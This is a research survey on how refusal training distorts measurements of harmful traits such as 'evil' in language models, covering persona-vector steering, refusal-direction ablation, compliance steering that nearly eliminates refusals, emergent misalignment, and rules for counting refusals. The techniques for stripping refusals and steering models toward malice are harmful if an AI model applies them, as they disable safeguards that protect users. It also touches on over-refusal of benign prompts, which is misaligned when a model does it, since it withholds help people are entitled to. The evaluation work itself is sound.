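# How refusal training contaminates measurement of harmful dispositions in language models

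## Trait scores, refusal training and the two ways to read a rise

Large language models can show stable behavioral tendencies, such as flattery or callousness, which researchers call dispositions or traits. Several groups now try to measure the harmful ones by questioning a model, reading its internal activity, or altering that activity and watching what changes. The result is usually a trait score, a number for how strongly the model shows the trait. Most models in public use have also gone through refusal training, which teaches them to decline requests their developers consider harmful. It is part of post-training, the stages that turn a raw text predictor into an assistant. Refusal training makes trait scores hard to interpret, because a question that might bring out malice is often one the model has learned not to answer. A malice score can therefore partly reflect how often the model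 refuses.

In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) tried to make gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, more "evil" by steering, which means adding a vector to the model's internal activations. The usual way to get such a vector starts with having the model write evil answers, but gpt-oss-20b refused to write any when its instructions contained the word "evil". So they took the vector from a public fine-tune of the same model that prioritises finishing the task over honesty, consent and authorisation. They added it to the unmodified model while it answered questions such as what to do with a neighbour's lost wallet full of cash. A judge, meaning a language model that grades another model's answers, scored the results for evil from 0 to 100. At the most effective setting, the average score was 61.61.

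Perhaps the vector made the model more malicious. Or perhaps it mostly stopped the model from declining, and the dark material was within reach all along. A little arithmetic shows why an average can't settle this. Suppose refused answers count as zero (not every study does this). Let r be the share of answers that are refusals and m the average score of the rest. The trait score is then

S = (1 − r) × m

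If refusals count as zero, a model that refuses 80% of the time and averages 60 when it answers scores 12. If its refusal rate falls to 20% and nothing else changes, it scores 48. A second model refuses 20% of the time throughout, but the average for its answers rises from 15 to 60, so its score also rises from 12 to 48.

The gpt-oss-20b result supports both readings. An ordinary assistant has no reason to refuse the wallet question and advises returning the wallet, so an evil answer there looks like a real change. But the scores had a standard deviation of 44.42, close to the maximum of about 48.6 possible for that average on a 0–100 scale, so most answers must have scored near one end or the other. Some of the low scores came from refusals. Zeng and colleagues saw the steered model write in its chain of thought (the reasoning before its answer) that it was heading toward harm, and then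 refuse. The average combines these refusals with harmless answers. Zeng and colleagues also did not test random vectors of the same size, which would have shown how much of the effect any steering of that strength produces.

### From activations to a score

A language model splits text into tokens, roughly word pieces, and represents each token as a long list of numbers. These lists pass through a stack of layers, and the numbers at any point are the model's activations. Each layer computes something from the list it receives and adds the result back to that list. Researchers call this running total the residual stream and write it h. It contains everything the layers have computed about the text so far, so it is a convenient place to measure the model or intervene on it.

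A trait direction is a vector in this space that raises or lowers a trait; many papers call it a persona vector, after work that Runjin Chen and colleagues published in 2025. Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering at the Source*, describe the recipe. It takes five pairs of opposite instructions, one inducing the trait and one suppressing it, and puts 20 questions to the model under each, for 200 answers in all. The researcher averages the activations over the answers that show the trait, does the same for the answers that don't, and subtracts:

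v = (mean of h over evil answers) − (mean of h over harmless answers)

The subtraction cancels only what the two sets share, such as topic and language. If the responses in the evil set comply with requests and those in the harmless set refuse, v includes that difference as well as the malice.

Steering then replaces h with h + αv at a chosen layer while the model writes. The number α sets the strength, and α = 0 leaves the model unchanged. Zeng and colleagues went up to 2.5, and their 61.61 came at the top of that range. Izawa and colleagues steered two chat models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, toward evil and five other traits. Strong steering made the text incoherent, while scores on a standard knowledge test hardly moved. A high trait score can therefore come from text that barely makes sense. When they counted only settings where coherence was at least 80 out of 100,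 the average evil score they could reach in the Qwen model with the common form of steering was 14.3.

The last possible source of error is the judge. In the gpt-oss-20b experiment, it had to return only a single integer, and it was a copy of gpt-oss-20b, so any blind spot in the model may have carried over into its grades. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) checked its judge against two people, who compared pairs of answers and agreed with the judge on evil in 93% and 97% of cases. This is only partly reassuring, because each pair set an answer that the judge had scored below 20 against one it had scored above 70. Contamination by refusals is more likely to show in the middle of the scale, where an answer half declines or provides something harmful with many warnings.

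### Four things behind one number

Whether an answer looks evil to a judge depends on at least four things, which can vary separately: whether the model recognises that harm is at stake, whether it is willing to answer, whether it is able to produce the harm, and whether it wishes to harm. Ability matters because a small model may agree to write malware but produce code that does nothing. The word "evil" properly applies to the wish, which here means only what behaviour can support, a tendency to bring harm about when nothing in the conversation calls for it.

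A model can become much more willing to answer harmful requests without being steered toward malice. Zhong and Li (2026), in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, steered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct toward a "compliant" character, and its refusals on 313 harmful requests fell from 97.4% to 1.6%. The model's ability also suffered, as 56.2% of the answers were degenerate text and 42.2% got past refusal.

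Two invented examples show why it matters whether a model is willing to cause harm or wishes to cause it. In the first, a landlord asks a model for a letter that will frighten a tenant into leaving, and the model writes it. This is harmful compliance, which means carrying out a harmful request. In the second, someone asks how to welcome back a colleague who has been ill, and the model suggests mentioning that nobody noticed she was gone, because it will make her easier to push around. This is volunteered malice, which means cruelty that nobody asked for. Losing the habit of refusing does not explain it, because the request contained nothing to refuse.

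*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's account of the character it wants its models to have, makes much the same distinction, holding uninstructed behaviour to a higher standard than instructed behaviour. It treats a financial adviser who moves a client's money into bad investments unasked as more culpable than one who does so on the client's orders.

Scoring rubrics often don't make this distinction. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) instructs its judge to count as evil both endorsing illegal acts, such as hacking or theft, and expressing an unprompted wish for power, such as talking of taking over the world when asked about dinner guests. Both are scored on one scale from 0 to 100, though the judge can give clear refusals a separate label. Zeng and colleagues instead include refusal in the scale itself, describing the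 low end of their evil trait as a model that "declines harmful framings and prioritizes user safety". Refusing is then the opposite of evil by definition, so a model that merely stops refusing already scores above the bottom of the scale.

### What a test is supposed to measure

In psychology, a construct is the attribute a test is meant to measure, and construct-irrelevant variance is the part of the differences in scores that comes from something else. For example, weak readers score lower on a mathematics test written in difficult English, so some of the variation in scores reflects reading ability. Similarly, when a test for malice gives lower scores to models that refuse more, some of the variation reflects refusal rather than malice.

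Measuring refusal separately and subtracting it may not be simple, because "how much a model refuses" looks like several quantities. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) found that a single underlying tendency to refuse could not explain which of 81 language models passed which of 398 prompts from HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. The best statistical model with one tendency predicted held-out answers with a log-loss of 0.322 (lower is better), against 0.258 for a model with three, one each for direct requests, requests inside a longer scenario, and requests for copyrighted text. This is perhaps unsurprising, since the copyright prompts make up a quarter of the set and seem an odd fit with the rest. Still, a correction that works for one kind of question may fail for another.

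Discriminant evidence is evidence that a score does not simply follow something it is supposed to be distinct from. The idea goes back to a 1959 paper by the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) applied it to 56 benchmarks and 53 language models. One benchmark meant to measure social bias ranked the models more like tests of reasoning than like other tests of bias, and safety benchmarks with the same label often agreed only weakly with each other. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks and found recurring choices of task and metric that undermine the claims people base on them. For a trait score, discriminant evidence would have to show that the score does more than rank models by how seldom they refuse.

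Some evidence of this kind favours a real trait. Moskvoretskii and colleagues built vectors for evil in the base version of OLMo-3-7B, which had not yet gone through post-training and so had few refusals to lose. Adding the vector raised the model's average evil score by 11.2 points, from 1.5. At five points during pretraining, they also tested random vectors and vectors from shuffled labels at the same strength. These had effects near zero, while the real vectors had three to ten times the effect. Lost refusals are therefore unlikely to explain much of the rise, at least in the base model. However, the base model was continuing sentences about a character called Alex, and writing a villain does not show that the model itself has a harmful disposition. The same vectors also raised evil scores in the finished chat model, but there lost refusals could again explain some of the rise.

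### Hidden traits and imitated ones

Refusals can push a score in either direction. In gpt-oss-20b, they hid evil behavior. The standard recipe produced no evil direction, but the borrowed vector drew out plenty of evil behavior. The first result alone could be misread as evidence that the model had no such disposition. Test designers call this kind of masking a floor, where scores pile up at the bottom of the scale and real differences below that point disappear.

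The OLMo work may contain a milder version of this problem. The effect of the evil vectors dropped during direct preference optimisation, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. Moskvoretskii and colleagues note that this is consistent with harm and refusal lying along different axes in the model. The drop alone would look much the same whether the trait had weakened or refusals had begun to hide it.

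A loss of refusals can also look like a rise in a trait. Zhong and Li built a vector from compliance and did not measure evil in their experiment on harmful requests. If they had used a judge that counts endorsing crime as evil, the vector would probably have raised evil scores by a large amount.

Refusals can also distort a comparison more subtly, by removing different answers from each of the two conditions. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) calls this safety selection and found it in a classic psychology experiment in which participants divide rewards between arbitrary groups. Each of the study's two personas sharply reduced refusals compared with no persona, so the favouritism score for each condition was based on a different selection of answers. In this case, the direction of the error is hard to predict.

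In a safety report, a low malice score from a model that refused most of the questions mainly reflects its refusals. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) showed in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* that deleting one vector from a chat model's activations largely disables these refusals. If the score is high after fine-tuning, the right fix depends on the cause. More refusal training may be enough if the model has lost its refusals, but if it has begun to be cruel without being asked, that training could hide the problem without fixing it.

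The same ambiguity arises in reverse when people try to remove a trait. If an engineer subtracts an evil direction and the evil score falls, the model may have become kinder, or it may just decline more often. In the second case, users get less help and the trait survives on every question the model still answers. Askell and colleagues warn against treating an unhelpful answer as automatically safe, but a trait score that improves when the model refuses builds in that assumption.

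### Refusal as part of character

There is a serious case for treating refusal as evidence of a model's dispositions, rather than as an obstacle to measuring them, as the discussion so far has done. When a pharmacist won't help a customer poison a relative, the refusal is good evidence of the pharmacist's character. If a model refuses for similar reasons, a test that excludes refusals discards part of what it was meant to measure, and a model that has stopped refusing has become worse in a sense that the word "evil" may fairly cover.

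Anthropic leans towards this view. Its document presents avoiding harm as a matter of good values and judgement more than of fixed rules, and Anthropic reports that training even a narrow behaviour "often has broad effects on the model's understanding of who Claude is". For example, a rule always to recommend professional help might teach a model that it cares more about covering itself than about the person it is helping. On this account, refusal training shapes the model's whole character, for better or worse, and undoing that training could change the character again. The document describes what Anthropic intends, however, and Anthropic admits that its models may fall short of it. Zhong and Li come closer to testing the idea. When they removed the compliant direction at a single late layer, refusals returned to 96.8%, while removing a random direction left them at 1.6%. They conclude that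 refusal is "not a self-contained safety mechanism" and depends on the model's persona.

This view seems partly right. The strong version, in which every refusal expresses character, is harder to accept, because a model can also learn to refuse based on a request's surface features, and such a refusal is little evidence of how it would behave elsewhere. The Zhong and Li result shows that a change of persona can switch refusals off, but not that a model without refusals becomes cruel to people who asked for nothing harmful. But if refusing and caring about harm share some of the same mechanisms, no procedure can cleanly separate their contributions to a trait score. A good test can then at most measure how much of a rise remains on questions that gave the model nothing to refuse.

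## How to count a refused answer

When a model declines to answer a test question, the researcher has to decide how to count the refusal. They can keep it in the total as a harmless response, drop it as missing data and score the rest, or treat it as a separate outcome and report its rate alongside the rate of malicious answers. The same transcripts can give very different trait scores depending on the choice.

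How to count a refusal depends on what the score is for. A company that wants to know how much malicious text its users will see can reasonably count refusals as harmless, since refusals contain no malice. This rule works less well for measuring a disposition, because a refusal doesn't show what the model would otherwise have written. Some tests of ability count refusals against the model. *JMed48k* (2026), a benchmark of Japanese medical licensing questions, marks a refusal as a wrong answer so that a model can't look more accurate by skipping hard questions. When a malice test counts refusals as harmless, a model can look less malicious by refusing.

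*GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values in which models choose between two options, treats refusals as missing data and reports how many there were. As a check, it repeats the analysis with each gap filled by the most common answer to that question. This check would add little to a malice test, because the most common answer there is usually harmless, so filling the gaps amounts to counting refusals as good answers. Some benchmarks use more than one rule. For example, *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) keeps refusals in the total where refusing is the right response and drops them where the judge has to compare an answer with a reference.

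Refusals can remove a whole trait from the results. Zeng and colleagues tallied 18 of their 19 general traits for gpt-oss-20b, leaving out evil because the model would not write evil examples. But they define a trait as "intractable" if, among other things, the model refuses to produce examples of it. By that definition, the model had five intractable general traits rather than the four in the tally.

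### One example under each rule

A hypothetical model receives the same 100 prompts before and after steering. Before steering, it refuses 80 and gives malicious answers to 4 of the other 20. After steering, it refuses 20 and gives malicious answers to 16 of the other 80.

| | Refusals | Harmless answers | Malicious answers | Malicious share of all | Malicious share of those answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
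| Before steering | 80 | 16 | 4 | 4% | 20% |
| After steering | 20 | 64 | 16 | 16% | 20% |

If refusals count as good answers, the model has become four times as malicious. If they count as missing data, nothing has changed. If they are a separate outcome, the refusal rate has fallen from 80% to 20% and the malicious share of the answers has stayed the same. An identity connects the three results:

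malicious share of all answers = (1 − refusal rate) × malicious share of those answered

Here "all answers" includes refusals. This is the formula for S from the previous section, with a share in place of an average score. Before steering it gives 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, and afterwards 0.8 × 0.2 = 16%. It also splits any change in the overall share into two parts:

change = (rise in answer rate) × (average malicious share of those answered) + (rise in that share) × (average answer rate)

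In the example, the first part is 0.6 × 0.2, or 12 percentage points, and the second is zero, so the whole rise comes from lost refusals.

The share of requests a model answers and the share of those answers that are harmful can also move in opposite directions. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026) tested ten models on harmful requests that each came with a web link. It recorded whether the model fetched the page and, if so, whether its final answer was harmful. Not fetching is roughly equivalent to refusing here, although a model can also fetch the page and then refuse. Qwen-2.5-14B fetched the page for 68.2% of requests in Hindi and 40.2% in English. When it did fetch the page, it gave a harmful answer slightly less often in Hindi, 71.8% of the time against 77.3%. A score based only on answers after a fetch would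 therefore make the model look slightly safer in Hindi, but multiplying the two rates gives a harmful outcome for about 49% of all requests in Hindi and 31% in English.

### What the refused prompts could hide

Neither percentage in the invented example shows what the model would have written if it had answered everything. That figure does have limits, though. If every refused prompt would have drawn a harmless answer, the malicious share under full answering equals the overall share. If every one would have drawn a malicious answer, it equals the overall share plus the refusal rate:

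overall share ≤ share under full answering ≤ overall share + refusal rate

Before steering, the share under full answering therefore lies between 4% and 84%, and afterwards between 16% and 36%. These ranges overlap, so the data are consistent with no change in malice (a constant 20%, for example), a rise of up to 32 points, or a fall of up to 68. The width of each range equals the refusal rate, so more prompts of the same kind would not narrow it. Narrowing it requires fewer refusals or further evidence about the refused prompts.

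We can narrow the range by assuming that the refused prompts resemble the answered ones. The malicious share of the answers then applies to all 100 prompts, so 20% is the right figure both times. But refusal training is meant to make a model refuse some prompts more than others, so this assumption needs evidence.

Suppose the steered model still answers the 20 prompts it answered before, and also answers 60 new ones. If 4 of its 16 malicious answers come from the old prompts and 12 from the new ones, the malicious share is 20% in each group, and the model's behaviour on the old prompts has not changed. If 10 come from the old prompts and 6 from the new ones, the malicious share on the old prompts has risen from 20% to 50%. The overall share is still 20%, because only 10% of the answers to the new prompts are malicious.

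The share can also go up when the disposition stays the same. Perhaps the 60 newly answered prompts are more provocative, and the original model would also have given malicious answers to 30 of them if it hadn't refused. With the 4 from the old prompts, that makes 34 malicious answers out of 80, or 42.5%. The share has more than doubled only because the model now answers the more provocative prompts it used to refuse.

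One remedy is to compare only the prompts that the model answers in both conditions. Nawal and colleagues did this for four proprietary models. In four languages with relatively little text on the web, such as Igbo and Lao, the models gave harmful answers after fetching a page 14.2 points more often on average than in English. When they compared only requests for which a model had fetched the page in both that language and English, the gap was at least 19.4 points in every language. The two figures average over models and requests slightly differently, but the requests for which the models fetched the page only outside English seem to have made the gap look smaller.

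A weakness of such a comparison is that the model's refusals determine which prompts it includes. A heavily safety-trained model may answer only the mildest prompts, which may reveal little malice in any condition. There may also be too few prompts for a precise estimate. In the invented example only 20 qualify, and 4 malicious answers out of 20 are compatible with a true rate from about 8% to 42%.

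### Refusals are not missing at random

Statisticians call data missing completely at random when the chance that an answer is missing depends on neither the question nor what the answer would have been. If refusals meet that condition, dropping them shrinks the sample but doesn't bias the results. *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (2026) puts safety refusals in this category, along with network delays and exceeded rate limits. That seems right for network delays, but whether a model refuses usually depends on the prompt.

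Refusal rates can vary widely with the persona a model is given. Sharma, Mampally and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Coherence*, had language models fill in a 20-item questionnaire about abortion stigma three times as each of 627 invented women. Only Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refused outright, and it did so at least once for 107 of the 627 personas. It refused at least once for 60.0% of personas aged 15 to 18, but for only 6.6% of those aged 19 to 24. The rate was 61.2% for personas who had not finished high school and 4.2% for those with some college education. It was 42.6% for very religious personas and 7.8% for somewhat religious ones.

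These groups overlap, since most of the teenage personas necessarily had little schooling. In some refusals, the model said that the prompt involved a minor. The figures therefore don't show which attribute triggered a refusal, but the remaining answers do over-represent some kinds of persona. This result comes from one fairly small model and a questionnaire that did not measure malice. Still, in any test with this pattern, a researcher who dropped the refusals would be scoring a different population from the one they had designed.

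Sharma and colleagues limited the damage from refusals by asking each question three times. The model refused all three times for only 17 personas, which the researchers dropped. For the other 90, they averaged the runs that produced answers. Repeated sampling is an easy way to recover missing answers as long as the model doesn't refuse every time. Since the researchers knew each persona's age, education and religion, they could in principle also have given more weight to answers from under-represented groups.

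A malice test probably has a worse problem, because whether the model refuses may depend on the answer it would have given. Refusal training targets the prompts most likely to lead to harm, so a model may refuse most often on the prompts where it would have been most malicious. Weighting by known features of the prompts would only partly correct for this.

### Harmless answers that are not refusals

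When a study reports only how many answers were harmful, readers may assume that the model refused the rest. Nawal and colleagues checked this assumption on 200 answers labelled non-harmful, taken from four open-weight models of 3 to 14 billion parameters that had to respond to harmful requests in Chinese or Hindi. A second automated judge classed only 40.0% of these answers as genuine refusals. It classed another 51.5% as either claims of trouble with the language or failures to produce a usable answer, and the remaining 8.5% as at least partly harmful.

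The 51.5% figure includes vague, generic replies, which might be a deliberate way of withholding help. Without them, it falls to 34.5%. No human checked the labels, so neither number is precise. Refusals were much more common in the proprietary models, making up more than three quarters of non-harmful answers in both languages. The problem therefore seems worst in small models working near the limit of their ability. Strong steering can also push a model close to that limit, and a steered model may look safe only because it can no longer write a harmful answer.

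The opposite mistake is to assume that a judge of harmful content will detect a problem with the refusals. *Refusal Is Not Scored* (Kashif, Sadek et al., 2026) tested this for social bias by asking three models about American and North Korean people with mental health conditions. In one dataset, Llama 3.1 refused 43 of 60 prompts about North Koreans but only 20 of 60 about Americans. Bias audits often discard such refusals before scoring, so they miss this difference.

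Putting the refusals back did not help, because of the seven scoring tools that Kashif and colleagues tried, those that could tell biased answers from unbiased ones mostly rated a polite refusal as unbiased. A judge built on the Mistral model had flagged answers about North Koreans 4.96 times as often as answers about Americans. The ratio fell to 3.78 when refusals were included, so North Koreans looked less badly treated even though the model being tested refused more often for them. One word list showed a wider gap, but only because it included "can" as an offensive term and so matched every "I can't".

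All the refusals came from one model, so the study is weak evidence of how common such gaps are. But however common they are, a judge that sees one answer at a time cannot detect a difference in refusal rates between two groups, no matter how good it is, because the difference appears only when answers are compared. The same problem arises when comparing trait scores before and after steering, so in both cases the researcher has to count the refusals separately.

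### Whether there is one refusal rate to count

The arithmetic above assumes that the refusal rate is a single quantity, which the audit of HarmBench by Stewart and colleagues gives reason to doubt. In the audit, one underlying tendency could not explain the results of 81 models on 398 prompts, so a refusal rate measured on a standard benchmark may not be suitable for correcting a trait score. The results came from HELM Safety, a public set of safety evaluations, and a model passed a prompt only if both automated judges gave its answer a perfect safety score.

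To test the idea of a single tendency, they began with a standard formula from educational testing, the two-parameter logistic model, or 2PL:

P(pass) = σ(a × (θ − b))

θ is the language model's tendency to refuse harmful requests, b is how hard the prompt is to pass, and a is how sharply the prompt separates models with low θ from those with high θ. σ turns the result into a probability. If the formula is right, each model needs only one θ. Stewart and colleagues fitted the formula to four fifths of the results and used it to predict the rest. They measured the errors by log-loss, which is lower when the formula gives a higher probability to what happened.

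Refusal is not a single attribute in this benchmark, since three factors predict outcomes better than one. The one-dimensional 2PL had a log-loss of 0.470, meaning it typically gave the actual outcome a probability of about 63%. The best one-dimensional formula, which also gives each prompt a minimum chance of passing, reached 0.322, or about 72%. The version with three named factors (direct, in-scenario and copyright requests) reached 0.258, or about 77%.

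The gap between 0.470 and 0.258 overstates the advantage of two factors over one, though. A simpler one-dimensional formula, which leaves out a, scored 0.330, so the 2PL was a poor example of a one-dimensional model. The fairer comparison is between 0.322 and 0.258. Much of that difference may come from the copyright prompts, where passing depends largely on whether the language model has memorised the text. When Stewart and colleagues removed those prompts, two factors still predicted better than one, but the scores were closer, at 0.278 and 0.293. The tendency to refuse direct requests also correlated strongly (0.785) with the tendency to refuse requests inside a scenario.

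A single refusal score can mislead. Among models with the same overall score, those from OpenAI and Anthropic passed at different rates on 13 prompts. Matching the models on a separate score for each of the three types of prompt left only one such difference. The overall score may have mixed different tendencies together, although matching on narrower scores can also hide real differences between developers.

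Stewart and colleagues acknowledge other limits of the audit. The 81 models are a convenience sample, and models from one developer often share training methods, so they are not independent cases. The strict pass mark ignores degrees of safety, and the two judges may be biased. The results come from one release of one benchmark, and they are evidence against a single dimension but don't establish how many there are. Some passing answers may also have been safe only because they were useless.

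Refusing harmless prompts appears to be a different tendency again. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) compared how often 21 models refused benign prompts with how often they gave unsafe answers to toxic ones, and found a correlation of −0.032. With so few models, the true correlation could still be about 0.4 in either direction. Airavata, an Indian model, refused 40.7% of benign prompts in one benchmark but still gave unsafe answers to 11.7% of the toxic ones. A refusal rate from another benchmark is therefore a poor basis for correcting a malice score, and it is safer to count refusals on the malice test's own prompts.

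### What to record for each answer

Al Hasan and Biswas give each answer one of three labels: refusal, safe compliance or unsafe compliance. These are enough for a model that writes normally, but strong steering can make a model's output incoherent, so steering experiments need a fourth label for incoherent answers.

Incoherent answers can change a result as much as refusals can. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes steering an ordinary model toward misaligned behaviour at increasing strengths. At a strength of 0.3, 98.1% of the answers were coherent and the misalignment rate was 45.4%. At 0.5, the misalignment rate was only 5.4%, but only 4.7% of the answers were still coherent, about 33 out of 700, and 87.4% of those were misaligned. Neither the 5.4% nor the 87.4% is much use alone, because the first mostly reflects incoherent text rather than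 a recovery and the second is based on very few answers.

Many studies drop incoherent answers, which raises the same question about the denominator. *Position* (2026) reports that 54 of a fine-tuned model's 918 coherent answers were misaligned, or 5.88%. The model wrote 1,200 answers in all, and 54 is 4.5% of that total. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) uses a single coherence threshold to screen out both gibberish and refusals. The threshold may not catch many refusals, because the judge has to rate clear, relevant and well-structured text as coherent, and "I can't help with that" could easily qualify. It is better to report coherence as a result and keep incoherent answers in the count, as *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) does.

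Each answer should therefore get one of four labels:

- Refused: the model declines the request and gives no substantial part of what the prompt asked for.
- Answered harmlessly: the model engages with the prompt, and the answer is not harmful.
- Answered harmfully: the answer contains the harm that the test is looking for, even if it comes with warnings.
- Incoherent: the text is broken, or misses the point so badly that it is not an answer.

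The four counts add up to the number of prompts, so readers can apply any of the counting rules afterwards and work out the bounds, treating incoherent answers as unknown, like refusals, if they wish. Each label should stay attached to its prompt, because a harmful answer that would be compliance if the request were harmful may be volunteered malice if the question was innocent. Keeping the prompts also lets readers limit a comparison to those the model answered both before and after steering.

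Some responses are hard to classify as answers or refusals. In one dataset that Kashif and colleagues used, 36 of the 297 responses they scored opened with a disclaimer about being an AI but still answered the question. These count as answers, but it is useful to record the disclaimer separately, because a model may start to hedge less before it starts to refuse less. Scorers should also note when a model declines because it can't read the language, since refusal training may have nothing to do with it.

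Searching for stock phrases is a risky way to find refusals. Kashif and colleagues' original search missed 20 refusals, all to North Korean prompts, because it looked for a straight apostrophe in "can't" and the responses used a curly one. Without those refusals, Llama seemed to refuse North Korean prompts in the second dataset 1.15 times as often as American ones, when the true ratio was 1.76. A judge model avoids this mistake, but Al Hasan and Biswas found that their two judges largely agreed on how often models refused benign prompts but disagreed much more about which answers were harmful. In a malice test, the harmful label most needs a second judge and a sample of answers checked by hand.

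## Refusal and the recognition of harm inside the model

The label on an answer shows whether a model refused, but not whether it represented the request as harmful. It might have refused because of one alarming word, or represented the request as harmful and answered anyway. To tell these cases apart, researchers examine the model's activations, and most start from a vector called the refusal direction.

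### Computing a refusal direction

Arditi and colleagues published the standard recipe in 2024. They ran a chat model on a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones, averaged the activations over each set, and subtracted:

r = (mean of h over harmful requests) − (mean of h over harmless requests)

They took the readings at the post-instruction tokens, the fixed markers that a chat format puts between the user's request and the model's reply. Each combination of layer and marker gives a different candidate for r, and they kept the one that controlled refusal best on other requests. To remove the direction, they took away the part of each activation that lies along it:

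h′ = h − (r̂ · h) r̂

Here r̂ is r scaled to length 1, and r̂ · h measures how much of that direction h contains. To add the direction, they steered with r in the usual way. They tested both removal and addition in 13 open-weight chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. Removing r largely stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones.

Removing the refusal direction hardly changed most benchmark scores. The exception was TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, repeated the removal in seven models, and TruthfulQA scores fell by 3.0 to 8.3 points. They also used optimisation to find directions that control refusal with fewer side effects, and removing those lowered TruthfulQA scores by about 40% less on average.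 The standard direction therefore probably contains something besides refusal.

### What the subtraction mixes together

The recipe compares harmful requests with harmless ones, yet people call the result a refusal direction. In a well-trained model, this comparison is almost the same as comparing refused requests with answered ones, because the model refuses nearly all the harmful requests and answers nearly all the harmless ones.

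Suppose, as a simplification, that a harmful request adds a vector a to the activations and a decision to refuse adds a vector b. If the model refuses 95% of harmful requests and 5% of harmless ones, the subtraction gives

harmful − harmless = a + (0.95 − 0.05) b = a + 0.9b

Some researchers compare refused requests with the rest instead, as *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) does. That sounds like a purer measure of refusal. But with equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests, 95% of the refused ones are harmful and only 5% of the answered ones are, so

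refused − answered = b + (0.95 − 0.05) a = b + 0.9a

Researchers compare vectors by their cosine, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. If a and b are equally long and at right angles, the two mixtures have a cosine of 0.99, so changing the labels has barely changed the direction.

Requests that the model handles wrongly, either by answering a harmful one or by refusing a harmless one, help separate recognition of harm from refusal. Subtracting the model's activations on answered harmless requests from those on answered harmful ones leaves a, the part that reflects harmfulness. Subtracting its activations on answered harmful requests from those on refused harmful ones leaves b, the part that reflects refusal. A model with very good refusal training makes few of these errors, so few such requests are available.

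### Two positions in the prompt

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, used these cases. They had noticed that chat models refuse far fewer harmful requests when the post-instruction markers are missing, even though the request is unchanged. Refusal might therefore form at the markers, after the model has read the request. So they compared two positions: the last token of the user's instruction and the last token of the whole prompt, after the markers.

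They averaged the model's activations for refused harmful requests and for answered harmless ones, both at the end of the instruction and at the end of the prompt. Then they checked which average was closer to the activations for harmful requests the model answered and harmless requests it refused. At the end of the instruction, the answered harmful requests were closer to the harmful average, and the refused harmless requests were closer to the harmless average. At the end of the prompt this reversed, and each group was closer to the average for requests that got the same response. Activations at the end of the instruction therefore seem to reflect harmfulness, and those at the end of the prompt seem to reflect refusal.

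This is only a correlation, and *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* includes an obvious counterargument. The second position might also encode the model's judgment of harmfulness, which could sometimes be wrong. A model that misclassified a harmful request as harmless would answer it, and its activations there would cluster with those for harmless requests.

To test whether models represent harmfulness separately from refusal, Zhao and colleagues built a harmfulness direction by subtracting the average activation for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones, both taken at the end of the instruction. In Llama 2, its cosine similarity with the refusal direction was only about 0.1. But adding either direction made models refuse harmless requests, so the researchers could not tell from refusals alone whether the two had different effects.

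They therefore designed a reply inversion task. After describing what a user wants to do, the prompt asks whether this could cause harm, and the model must answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. Recognising harm now calls for an answer that sounds like agreement. Zhao and colleagues give these typical results:

| Request | No steering | Harmfulness direction | Refusal direction |
|---|---|---|---|
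| Harmless | "No" | "Certainly" (added) | "No" (added) |
| Harmful | "Certainly" | "No" (subtracted) | "No" (added) |

The harmfulness direction changes the model's verdict in both rows, as expected. The refusal direction mostly leaves the verdict unchanged on harmless requests, but on harmful ones it changes "Certainly" to "No", which taken literally is a verdict that the request is safe. Zhao and colleagues explain that the refusal direction pushes the model towards words that express refusal, including "No".

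That explanation fits both rows. But if the refusal direction produces "No" regardless of the model's judgement of harm, then the "No" on harmless requests does not show that the judgement was unchanged. The task is therefore good evidence that the harmfulness direction changes the judgement, but weaker evidence that the refusal direction doesn't.

The LessWrong commenter jamies raised a related problem. The "refusal rate" in the results is the share of "No" answers, but a model that says "No" here has answered the question rather than declined to answer it. The commenter suggested that the experiment might even undermine the claim that the refusal direction controls refusal. Zhao confirmed the definition and replied that the direction's name mainly describes its function, which is to elicit refusal words. Zhao added that these words can mean declining or something shallower, depending on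 the context. Without the forced choice, Zhao expected the model to sometimes decline and sometimes answer something like "No".

The reply leaves open whether these models have any general notion of declining or only a habit of producing certain words. Neutral answers, such as two letters, would make the task cleaner, but *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* gives evidence that a letter format itself makes models refuse less.

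### The separation in newer models

Later work has mostly found the same separation, but its size depends on where the directions are taken. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, examined gpt-oss-20b, which reasons at length before it answers. A harm direction taken at the end of the instruction separated harmful from harmless requests by about five standard deviations. Its cosine with a refusal direction from further downstream was 0.16, so the two were close to perpendicular. When both directions came from the end of the instruction, their cosine was 0.977, but Reblitz-Richardson discounts this figure because the two contrasts used overlapping requests, the mixing problem from the algebra above. Inside the model's reasoning, the cosine was 0.49.

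Reply inversion held up less well. The harm direction flipped 33% of replies in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. It seemed to flip 23% in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, but when Reblitz-Richardson repeated the test and added a random vector of the same length for comparison, the harm direction flipped none. The causal claim therefore has support from fewer models than the geometric one.

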